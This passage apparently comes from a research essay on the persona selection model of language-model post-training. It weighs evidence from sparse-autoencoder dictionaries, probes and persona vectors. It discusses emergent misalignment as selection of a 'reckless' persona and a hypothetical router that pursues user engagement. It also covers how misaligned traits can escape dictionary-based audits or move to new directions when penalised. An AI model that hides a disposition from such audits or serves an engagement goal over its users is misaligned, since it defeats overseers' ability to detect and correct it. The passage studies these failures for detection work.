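If pre-training did create these personas, post-training may mostly choose among them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea and credits it to many earlier writers. On their account, a base model learns from its training text to simulate people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

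One strict version treats fine-tuning as evidence about which character is speaking. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the speaker is a careful adviser rather than a reckless one, and each bad answer in the training data is 10 times as likely to come from the reckless adviser. After three bad answers, the odds are 1,000 to 99 in favour of the reckless adviser, a probability of about 91%. Three good answers, each 10 times as likely to come from the careful adviser, would return the odds to 99 to 1. On this view, re-alignment can be quick because the model can represent both advisers throughout and training doesn't have to erase either one. Marks and colleagues consider this strict version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

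The case that post-training mainly changes which persona a model selects rests partly on transfer. Dictionaries trained on a base model usually work on the post-trained model, as this view would predict. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature is also cited as evidence. The steering evidence is much stronger than the reconstruction evidence, since even dictionaries with nearly random directions can reconstruct activations fairly well.

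*Whether, Not Which* (2026) offers some further support. It found that probes for emotion were equally accurate on base and instruction-tuned models, although tuning rearranged how the models represented emotions. This shows that the concepts were available before post-training, but probe accuracy can't show whether the Assistant's behaviour depends on them.

Other evidence suggests that misalignment involves more than selecting the wrong character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that bad fine-tuning also damages the mechanisms a model uses to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, a mitigation would have to repair those mechanisms as well as restore the right character.

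Marks and colleagues report a puzzling case in which the Assistant's preferences affected how the model completed a user's message. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and a harmful one. In one example, the model gave the preferred outcome a probability of 88% and the harmful one 1%. Its base model usually gave each outcome about 50%.

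They are unsure how much of an AI system's behaviour personas can explain. One possibility they discuss is a "router", a simple mechanism learned in post-training that switches between personas to serve a goal none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged. In such a model, every persona could come from pre-training and every persona direction could transfer, even if the router were new.

### Concepts missing from the dictionary

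Marks and colleagues also warn about a streetlight effect, the bias that comes from searching where it is easiest to look. Representations inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those a model learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers will mostly find inherited ones, and the evidence will favour persona selection too strongly.

The problem is likely to be worse with a base model's dictionary, which has no feature for a concept created in post-training. The autoencoder may reconstruct part of the concept from unrelated old features, and the rest will be left in the reconstruction error. An auditor who reads only the features would see old concepts and might conclude that the model had no new ones.

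A good overall score wouldn't rule this out, because a concept that appears at only a few tokens barely changes an average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid this problem because persona vectors don't depend on a dictionary, but they too looked only for traits they had chosen in advance.

The hypothetical model's projection on the old evil direction could have fallen to 0.2 because the disposition now depends on a new direction, which none of the measurements so far could detect. Nadaf cites a real case from Chen and colleagues, in which penalizing a trait's direction during training failed because the model came to represent the trait along other directions.

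Old concepts may also stay dormant and harmless while a new mechanism, such as a router, controls when the model uses them. Researchers could look for such a mechanism by running the splicing test on behaviour instead of average loss, splicing the base dictionary into the mitigated model and checking whether the misbehaviour returns. If it does, and the same splice does not make a never-misaligned model misbehave, the mitigation probably depends on something in the reconstruction error. Researchers could then add the error back by itself at different layers to find where the missing part acts.
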